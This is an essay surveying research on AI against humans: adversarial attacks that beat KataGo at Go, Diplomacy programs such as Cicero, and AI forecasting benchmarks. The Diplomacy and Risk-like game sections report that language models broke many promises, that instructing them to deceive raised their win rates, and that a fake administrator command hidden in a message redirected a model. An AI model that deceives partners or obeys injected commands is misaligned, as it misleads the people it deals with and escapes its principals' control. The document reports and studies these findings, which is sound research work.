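Self-play can leave such a weakness uncorrected because KataGo plays only against copies of itself, which misjudge the same positions. If both copies evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither will play the hundred moves needed to surround it, so the ring survives and nothing corrects the error. The classic proofs that self-play approaches an equilibrium don't rule this out, because they assume that each player can find the best response to the other's past play, which here would be to surround the ring.

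### Three attempts at a repair

A novice can learn to defend against the ring in a few minutes, so it seemed likely that a superhuman program could too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

Wu had already started the first defence in December 2022, when 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from hand-written positions in which the trick was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but new ones beat KataGo. One used a different trick, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls the "gift attack". KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training,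 and Tseng and colleagues then beat the updated program with a larger, oblong ring.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness, because it could lead a network to evaluate a group's safety by a local method that fails on large loops. The transformer program played at about the level of the best humans when it searched enough.

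| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
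| Nine-round arms race | Ring, same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computing as the program it attacked, but it almost never won once that program searched more deeply. The last adversary in the series kept winning against deep search, but training it took 26% as much computing as training the defender. Blocking a fixed attack also took little computing. During the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

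However, KataGo learned to resist particular rings without learning what makes rings dangerous in general. A small change in the stones inside the ring was enough to make the program fail again, though people found little difference in difficulty between the variants. The transformer result also makes the convolutional design unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though they can't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that seek an equilibrium or keep a varied population of opponents, but did not test whether those would work in Go.

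### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

By March 2026, KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the ring positions it had once misjudged, according to Wu's interview with Go Magic. Wu still considered the underlying research problem unsolved. The danger to a ring depends on its size, the eyes inside it, the number of empty points next to each group, and any other groups involved in the fight. These factors combine in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of every combination, so the network will probably still misjudge some. Wu observes that people can often grasp the key idea from a few examples.

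Researchers have also changed the networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, partly to handle circular patterns. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of this general kind was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. KataGo itself has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These gains are in average strength, and measuring how much the worst case has improved would require training new adversaries.

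### What the attackers had that a real opponent might lack

KataGo lost because it misjudged the position, not because its opponent was unpredictable. The adversary's plan was visible on the board for a hundred moves. The Go results are therefore poor evidence that reactivity or concealment limits what AI can do. They do show that a program can be better than every human on average without being able to guarantee a good result against every strategy.

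The ring adversary found the flaw by practising only against fixed copies of KataGo, which took 2,223 days of processor time, the equivalent of running one processor for six years. A government facing an enemy's AI in a single war would have no such copy to practise on. Nobody can play thousands of games against a fixed copy of a human champion either, so nobody knows how many strange weaknesses a similar search would find in people.

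But an attacker doesn't always have to practise on the target. Pelrine learned the trick from games against one program and used it against others, and players beat FineArt without access to its network. If a military or commercial AI resembles systems that anyone can download, its opponents could look for flaws in those systems and hope the target shares them. This makes Weisiger's warning about blind spots in military AI more serious than the effort the original search took would suggest.

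Much would then depend on how fast the target could learn. The KataGo that Pelrine beat would have lost to the same ring the next day, whereas a person who had lost two games that way would start to watch for it. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update a program while an attacker is probing it. Such a program would need either to learn from a few losses, which KataGo's network does badly, or to have people who notice the pattern and intervene. Without either, an opponent who found a flaw in one copy of a widely used system could exploit it in every other copy until someone fixed it.

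## Diplomacy: why practice against copies fails with human partners

Unlike in Go or two-player poker, a program playing the board game Diplomacy needs its opponents' help, because a player without allies rarely gets far. Programs that practise only against copies of themselves learn to cooperate with those copies and then do badly among people. The programs that have done well in the full game against people all learned partly from records of human play.

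### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers just before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins. If nobody does, researchers usually score each player by squaring their number of centres and dividing the result by the sum of all seven players' squares. Seven equally good players would each average a seventh, or 14.3%.

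On each turn the players first talk in private, two at a time, and may promise anything, but no rule enforces their promises. Then they all write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. Since every unit has the same strength, a lone attack on a defended province fails. The attacker needs support from another unit nearby, which may belong to another player, and the support counts only if it matches the attacker's move exactly. A player therefore has to ask rivals for help and then guess whether they will give it.

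In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. Most early research used this version. It is still hard, because a unit has about 26 legal orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a single turn.

### Why an equilibrium is not enough

The seven scores add up to 100%, so one player's gain comes from the others. But the minimax theorem covers only two players. With seven, any two can gain together at the expense of the rest if they can coordinate.

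Suppose two allies, North and South, want to take a province that a third player is defending. One has to attack while the other supports. The attacker gets the province, worth 2, and the supporter gains 1 from the enemy's loss. If both attack or both support, nothing happens.

| (North's gain, South's gain) | South attacks | South supports |
|---|---|---|
| **North attacks** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **North supports** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

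"North attacks, South supports" is a Nash equilibrium, because either player would get nothing by deviating alone, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each player attacks at random two times in three, but then they succeed only four times in nine and average 2/3 each. An average of 2/3 is also the most either player can guarantee whatever the other does. Playing safe served Moriarty well, but here it earns less than supporting a partner's successful attack.

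The payoffs don't determine which ally should attack, so the right choice depends on what the other player expects, as it does when choosing which side of the road to drive on. Suppose copies of a program have learned that the northern player attacks, while people let the player with the larger army attack. Within either group, players average 1.5. If the larger army is in the north half the time, the two conventions agree half the time, and a program paired with a human averages 0.75. Further practice against copies won't help, because each copy is already making the best response to the others.

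### DORA, trained from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* with DORA, a program that learned only by self-play. On each turn, one neural network generates plausible orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. DORA then uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among these orders.

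They first tested DORA on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules but leaves nobody to ally with. DORA beat top human players of the variant, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but exploitable, and an opponent trained specifically to beat it won more than 85% of the time.

In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended on the other programs in the game. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot was an earlier program that had learned from human games. The "human-started" program also began by imitating people and then improved through self-play, but it still chose from the moves that the imitation suggested.

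| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The human-started program beat SearchBot easily but did very badly among DORAs, so these scores measure how well a player fits in with the other players as well as how skilled it is. The two DORAs in the last two rows differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet each scored far below an equal share among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the training runs had probably reached different equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game, although it had been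 enough for Pluribus in six-player poker.

### Diplodocus and the pull towards human play

Starting from human play does not fully solve the problem, because a program that then trains freely against itself drifts away from human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to language. Programs that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not speak English, and an English speaker would find them useless as partners.

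Their solution, a program called Diplodocus, keeps pulling self-play back towards what people do. In its calculations, each player tries to maximise

expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the set of probabilities that the player gives to its possible actions, and τ is the set that a network trained to imitate people would give. D measures how far apart they are. It is zero when they agree and grows as π favours actions that people seldom choose. The number λ sets how much this distance costs. For given play by the others, the best probability for an action is proportional to

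τ(action) × e^(expected score / λ)

Suppose people in some position choose plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time, although B would raise a player's expected score by two percentage points, or 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of 12%, close to the human 10%. At 0.01 the probability is 45%, and at 0.0001 the player is practically certain to choose B. A player with a high λ therefore mostly follows habit, and lowering λ makes the player rely more on calculating expected scores.

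Diplodocus models the other players using a mixture of λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001. It therefore plays by calculation but treats the other players as acting partly out of habit.

A simpler approach would be to train a network to imitate people, then train a program to play the best response to that network. Bakhtin and colleagues built such a program, BRBot, for comparison. But networks trained to imitate people tend to play worse than the people they imitate, so BRBot learns to rely on blunders that good players don't make.

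The four programs in the tournament, two versions of Diplodocus plus BRBot and DORA, played 50 games each. Every game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. 62 people took part, from beginners to experts. The ranking below covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and corrects for the strength of their opponents and the countries they were assigned.

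| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger pull in training | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus, weaker pull in training | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

DORA and Diplodocus were trained in largely the same way, except that Diplodocus was also trained to stay close to human play, so the gap between their scores is good evidence that staying close matters. The evidence that Diplodocus beats the best humans is much weaker. The standard error is four percentage points for its average score and six for the top human's, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't settle the question. Three experts also judged the programs' play without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like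 to cooperate with.

### Cicero learns to talk

Full Diplomacy adds the private conversations. Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described in December 2022, joined a planner like that of Diplodocus to a language model. The language model had trained on internet text and then on human Diplomacy games, from a collection that included 12.9 million messages. Before sending a message, Cicero goes through roughly these steps:

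1. It predicts every player's orders from the board and from its conversations so far. The prediction starts from what people tend to do after such messages, and shifts towards what would benefit the player concerned.
2. It chooses the orders that do best against those predictions.
3. It picks an "intent", which pairs its own planned orders with orders it would like the other player to give. These have to be orders that the other player might plausibly agree to.
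4. The language model writes a message that fits the intent.
5. Filters throw out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much to an enemy.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. In one test position, it was playing France and had offered England a truce, and its next move depended on which of three replies England gave. When England accepted, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and began to pull back. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and kept its armies on the coast. When England agreed on condition that Cicero abandon two important provinces, Cicero withdrew a fleet but kept its armies in place, because the full deal would have left it too exposed. Cicero discounts a promise when keeping it would be against the promiser's interests, and it has no separate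 system for detecting lies.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who had not been told that they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

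Bakhtin and colleagues note that the league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which left little time for detailed bargaining and may have hidden some of Cicero's mistakes. They also note that Cicero considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### How much the talking helped

A program that plans well could win even if its conversation contributes little. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of planning and conversation. They ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats and let three of the seven send messages, which were ordinary in some games, limited to statements about moves in others, and taken at random from old games in others. The best kind of message gained a player about 0.2 supply centres over random ones, a difference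 indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

Results from games between copies of Cicero are weaker evidence about human partners than they look. The copies already share expectations about how everyone will play, so they have much less to gain from talking than two strangers trying to agree on who attacks.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, some against top players. Since it held 59% of the seats, it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. But the games support the doubts about its conversation. When Cicero suggested a move that a person hadn't been planning, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person.

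This time the players knew that some opponents were programs, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which ones. This seems to have changed how they behaved. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies and only 45 of those to other people, though they sent Cicero only a little over twice as many messages. They also suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke its commitments less often than they did, according to an automatic and rather error-prone check. In Diplomacy, a program that people recognise and distrust may lose allies, however good its plans are. This kind of reactivity doesn't arise in Go, where a program doesn't need its opponent's trust. Cicero still won most of these games, but with so many copies of itself at the table, it had fewer people to persuade than in the league.

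### General language models since 2025

Cicero was built specifically for Diplomacy, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general language models can play the full game without special training if software describes the board in words and lists the legal moves. Larger models generally scored higher, but instructions also mattered a great deal. One small model playing as France won three games in ten with basic instructions, and nine in ten when told to attack more and stop holding its units in place.

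The models also broke many of their promises. In an automated count, four models broke between 35% and 51% of them, with the highest rate for promises to support another player's units. The tests are weak evidence of how these models would do among people, because the model under test always played France against six copies of one small model. Some of the methods that worked on such opponents would hardly work on a person. In a separate experiment, a fake administrator's command hidden in a message shifted another small model's allegiance more than twice as far as the best ordinary persuasion did.

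In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play the version without talking. It chooses orders one unit at a time, which avoids having to consider every combination at once. The tests included no human players. In a pool of programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, against 20.8% for Cicero, with about 1.5% as much training data. Neither searched ahead in that comparison, but DipLLM also did better when Cicero was allowed to. Human play still influenced DipLLM's training, because the training games came from a program that imitates people and the method for valuing moves used the same penalty for straying from human play.

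*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models negotiate. Li and colleagues used a language model to label eight tactics in records of human games, including reasoning, apologies, compliments and building rapport. Players who used any of these tended to gain more supply centres that year, and the link was strongest for concrete talk about moves. The tactics may not have caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may have more to discuss. When small language models wrote replies in 1,000 of the same situations, their mix of tactics differed clearly from the human one. Training them on messages from successful human players narrowed the gap, though they still fell short at reassuring others and sharing personal thoughts. Li and colleagues did not test whether the more human style wins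 games.

### People against AI players in Cooperate to Compete

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put people and recent language models in the same games. They designed a four-player game based on Risk, with a small map so that planning would matter less and negotiation more. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Players negotiate in private and, as in Diplomacy, their deals are not binding. They can also place troops on a rival's territory as a favour.

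Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with AI models in place of the humans. With four players per game, an equal share of wins would be 25%.

| Player in the human's seat | Games won | Promises of troops per deal | Offers accepted without a counteroffer | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
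| People | 41.5% | 0.06 | 56% | 65% |
| AI models, on average | 22.0% | 0.38 | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 0.52 | 80% | 78% |

People did much better than the average model and about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest entry. People haggled more and rarely promised troops, while Gemini was generous and kept more of its agreements. The difference between people and the average model in keeping agreements could easily be due to chance.

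Negotiation mattered in this game. Models won 22.2% of their games when they could negotiate and 12.3% when they were barred from it. Telling them to bargain harder raised their win rate to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. But those gains came against other AI models, which accepted most offers unchanged, and people might be harder to take advantage of.

The same caution applies to the comparison with Gemini. It shows that Gemini was about as good as non-expert human players at beating a table of AI models, but not how Gemini would do at a table of people.

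### Evidence against expert players

Programs have clearly beaten top humans only in the two-player variant, where nobody needs a partner. In the seven-player game without talk, Diplodocus played at least at expert level, but 50 games per version were too few to show that it was better than the best players. With talk, Cicero placed near the top of a fast online league whose members didn't know they were playing against a program. No Diplomacy program has played the equivalent of the Stratego match, a long series against a world champion who knows the opponent is a program and has time to prepare. The studies of general language models and DipLLM didn't include expert human players. Newer models may well be stronger than any of these, but their results against one another wouldn't prove it, as the two DORAs showed.

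### What human records supply

To do better than humans at Diplomacy, a program has to predict them to some extent, because its best move depends on which of several workable arrangements the other players have in mind. Libratus, by contrast, could ignore the habits of the professionals it played.

Predicting human play is feasible, partly because allies want to be predictable to each other. A player may need to hide an attack from an enemy, but has just as much reason to make it obvious to the partner who is supposed to support it. Conventions survive because everyone gains from keeping them, so people don't abandon them once they are noticed, and a program can learn them from old games. Self-play lacked information about which conventions people use, and human records supplied it. This counts against the view that learned systems must fail wherever people respond to one another, though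 it also means that more computing power alone would not have made DORA play well with people.

Cicero's planner and language model drew on 125,261 online games. No such archive exists for coalition talks or peace conferences. General language models offer a partial substitute because they have learned a lot from ordinary writing about how people bargain. Gemini matched the students at Cooperate to Compete without any practice at the game. It is not yet known how well this knowledge works against experienced negotiators. O'Neill and colleagues expect that self-play may fail to teach a program how to handle opponents with varied goals and weaknesses, which is much the same problem that DORA had.

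Records of people will also be less useful if many of the other players are AI systems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly in games of pure coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Over four generations of OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A negotiator that had learned what to expect from one model could be badly wrong about its successor.

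## Political forecasting: AI systems against the best human forecasters

A Diplomacy program chooses from a list of legal orders, but a government can do things nobody has thought of. People still put probabilities on elections, ceasefires and leaders' decisions, and some do it far better than others. In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast such events much better than well-trained people.

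*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where machines far outstrip people because speed matters so much. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They admit that the prediction is hard to make exact, because people have minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration, that a machine might avoid.

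AI systems were well behind the best human forecasters when the essay came out. By the autumn of 2026 they had roughly caught up.

### How much error is avoidable

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, makes the idea of unavoidable error precise. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
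- A forecast of 80% for an event that doesn't happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster faces many events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and says 70% every time. The average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and nobody who knows only that chance can expect to do better. Someone who says 60% every time averages 0.22. An error of ten percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 to a score that depends mostly on luck, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a very good one.

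But 0.21 is the limit only for people who can't tell these events apart. A better-informed forecaster who could see that half of them have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance would average 0.17. The unavoidable error depends on what a forecaster knows and can work out from it, so people could be near their limit while a machine with more information had a lower one.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people can't judge how random the world is from their own limited understanding of it. Human methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, which shows that people can mistake their own limits for limits on what can be predicted. But a protein's shape follows from its chemistry, whereas an election may depend on choices that nobody has made yet, which more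 knowledge of the present can't reveal.

AI systems can take in more information about current events than a person can. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an AI forecaster built by Preseen, a company he works with. For one question it read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He now thinks that people often substitute judgement for analysis they don't have time to do, and that an AI can do the analysis.

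### ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political predictions in the 1980s. In 2005 he reported that the experts had done little better than "dart-throwing chimps" (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later found a small group of people who did much better, and called them superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of superforecasters with AI.

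Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of violent incidents in conflicts. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and other public forecasting sites. The institute converts Brier scores to an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. Always saying 50% therefore earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford gives these scores for October 2026:

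| Forecaster | ForecastBench index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| General language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

The specialised systems wrap language models in software that searches for news, breaks a question into smaller ones and combines several forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of these systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, made by Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also did better than the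 superforecasters on market questions, where the superforecasters had clearly led the best AI in April.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and this comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

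*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reconstructs the adjustment for market questions as a forecaster's Brier score minus the score the market price would have earned on the same questions. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the price scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.0220 on its own, later set of questions.

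This is a fair comparison only if the price is equally hard to beat on both sets. Dominus found that forecasters in general do better against the price when it is close to 50%, but correcting for the different mix of questions changed the superforecasters' margin by just 0.0006. A bigger problem is that the superforecasters' margin is based on only 57 questions, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.0354, a range that easily includes Cassi's margin.

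Forecasters also see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due, which makes it hard to tell how much of a score is their own work. The institute's own simple AI forecasters typically scored 68.1 on market questions when they had the price. On the same questions without it, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%. The superforecasters had the price too, and some of them referred to it when explaining their forecasts.

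Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although earlier trials had found that teams beat individuals, and they hardly updated their forecasts. The company's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that they had to answer many questions in little time, with about eight people on each question. The company's clients usually get at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in.

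Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its objections are sound. On ForecastBench, AI appears to have matched superforecasters working quickly and separately, which is a lower standard than the best that people can do together. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A different series of tests had already addressed most of these problems.

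### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has compared people with AI on the same new questions since 2024. It picks a team of professional forecasters based on their records on the site, and a team of the ten best bots based on their results on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 the two teams answered 99 questions in common. Each professional had three days per question and could see and discuss the others' forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see what the professionals had said.

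On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave 50% to the eventual outcome and the professionals gave 61%, the bots score about −20. That was their average in the second quarter of 2025:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
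| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −0.26 is the difference between forecasts of 50% and 50.1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for this gap, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better. Good Judgment's statement in July that Metaculus's professionals had led "by a large margin" described the earlier seasons.

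In the newer results, either side could be slightly ahead. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) gives a plausible range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score. A season of that size is therefore too small to distinguish a tie from an AI lead of two points, and Narayanan and Kapoor might have to decide whether a lead of about that size is meaningful. The best individual forecasters were still human, though by a smaller margin than before. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

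People and AI systems also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. On August 20, an AI called laertes was winning the summer Cup with 661 points, and the best human had 621. AI systems held five of the top ten places. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reported the spring result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), warns that such contests involve a lot of luck.

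Rankings in the Cup also depend on who counts as a competitor. One of Metaculus's own bots, built on a general language model, came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, in the top 3%. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Including casual entrants, who answer a few questions and leave, raises everyone else's percentile.

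### Whether parity means a shared ceiling

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. But an AI that will eventually become much better than people would also be roughly equal to them for a time. The Metaculus scores don't yet distinguish these cases, because the change from spring to summer was too small to show whether progress had slowed. Scores from the next few seasons should be more informative.

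Some evidence suggests that neither side has reached the limit. Two forecasters who had the same information and made the best possible use of it would give the same probability for every event, but the two Metaculus teams gave different ones. The width of the plausible range for spring implies that scores typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, which is the gap in score between forecasts of 50% and 60%.

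When equally accurate forecasters disagree, it is possible to do better than both. For any yes-or-no question, the squared error of the average of two forecasts is lower than the average of their two squared errors by exactly

(difference between the forecasts)² ÷ 4

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, that is 0.0025. The Metaculus bots show the same effect. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals in the spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. So some of the remaining error is avoidable, but this method detects only a little of it. It can't measure how much better a forecaster would do by understanding something that both teams had missed.

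Even if the best AI never became more accurate than the best people, it could still produce far more forecasts. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. A government with an AI forecaster could ask about every minister in every neighbouring country each morning, and so have forecasts on thousands of questions that no analyst had time to consider.

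### Results by topic and horizon

An average score can hide large differences between topics. Elections should be among the easier political events to forecast, because polls measure how people intend to vote and millions of individual decisions partly cancel out. A leader's decision to fire a minister or walk out of talks should be harder to forecast, because it depends on one person, who may be hiding a plan or may not have one yet.

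The published comparisons provide little evidence about political questions in particular. Metaculus's spring analysis covered geopolitics, elections, technology, sport and other topics, but it broke down the results by question format rather than topic. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions, and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so that last figure could easily be luck. ForecastBench separates dataset questions from market questions, which doesn't help much either. Good Judgment points out that the market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the answer was nearly settled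 before anyone made a forecast.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment expects people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines rely on past data. Metaculus's results count against a strong version of this claim, since all its questions were about events that hadn't happened when the bots answered, and many had no long series of data behind them. A weaker version may be right, but it would apply to people too. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving, that year, one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. AI solving one doesn't discredit a 5% forecast, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to excuse. These errors, which machines and people shared, fit MacIntyre's argument that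 radically new ideas are unpredictable.

There is more reason to expect a ceiling at long horizons. Tetlock's early research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Some of that fall would affect any forecaster. Suppose a forecaster knows that a prime minister has a constant 2% chance of losing office each month. The chance of surviving one month is 98%, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.02. The chance of surviving five years is about 30%, and the expected score is 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A less skilled forecaster who says 40% instead of 30% has an expected score only 0.01 worse.

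This example assumes that nobody can learn which months are dangerous. Someone who knew about a plot in the cabinet could forecast much better over the next few weeks, but probably not over five years, because most of the plots that matter haven't started. Knowing more about the present therefore helps less over longer horizons, for a machine as much as for a person.

Neither of the big comparisons can yet test long-range forecasting. ForecastBench includes questions about events from a week to ten years away, but mostly the short-range ones have resolved, and the events in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved within about five months. The delay will remain a problem because a ten-year forecast made in 2026 will be scored in 2036, when nobody will still be using the system that made it. Researchers can test a new system on old events instead, but only if it hasn't already learned how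 they turned out.

### Spectators and participants

Most of these questions are about events that the forecast can't influence. For example, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April. Even when the question was strategic, such as whether the United States would attack Iran, the forecaster was only an observer. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that political prediction will stay less accurate than weather forecasting because governments react to one another. The AI systems that matched the professionals had to account for those reactions, but they didn't have to deal with anyone reacting to what they did.

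A government that uses a forecast to choose its next move can influence the event it is forecasting. Knowing the probability that a neighbour will seize a disputed island is less useful to it than knowing how a warning, a concession or silence would change that probability. De Neufville similarly complains that the single probabilities human forecasters have produced give little to act on to decision-makers, who need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. A system must be able to answer conditional questions well, such as "if we do X, what follows?", in order to plan.

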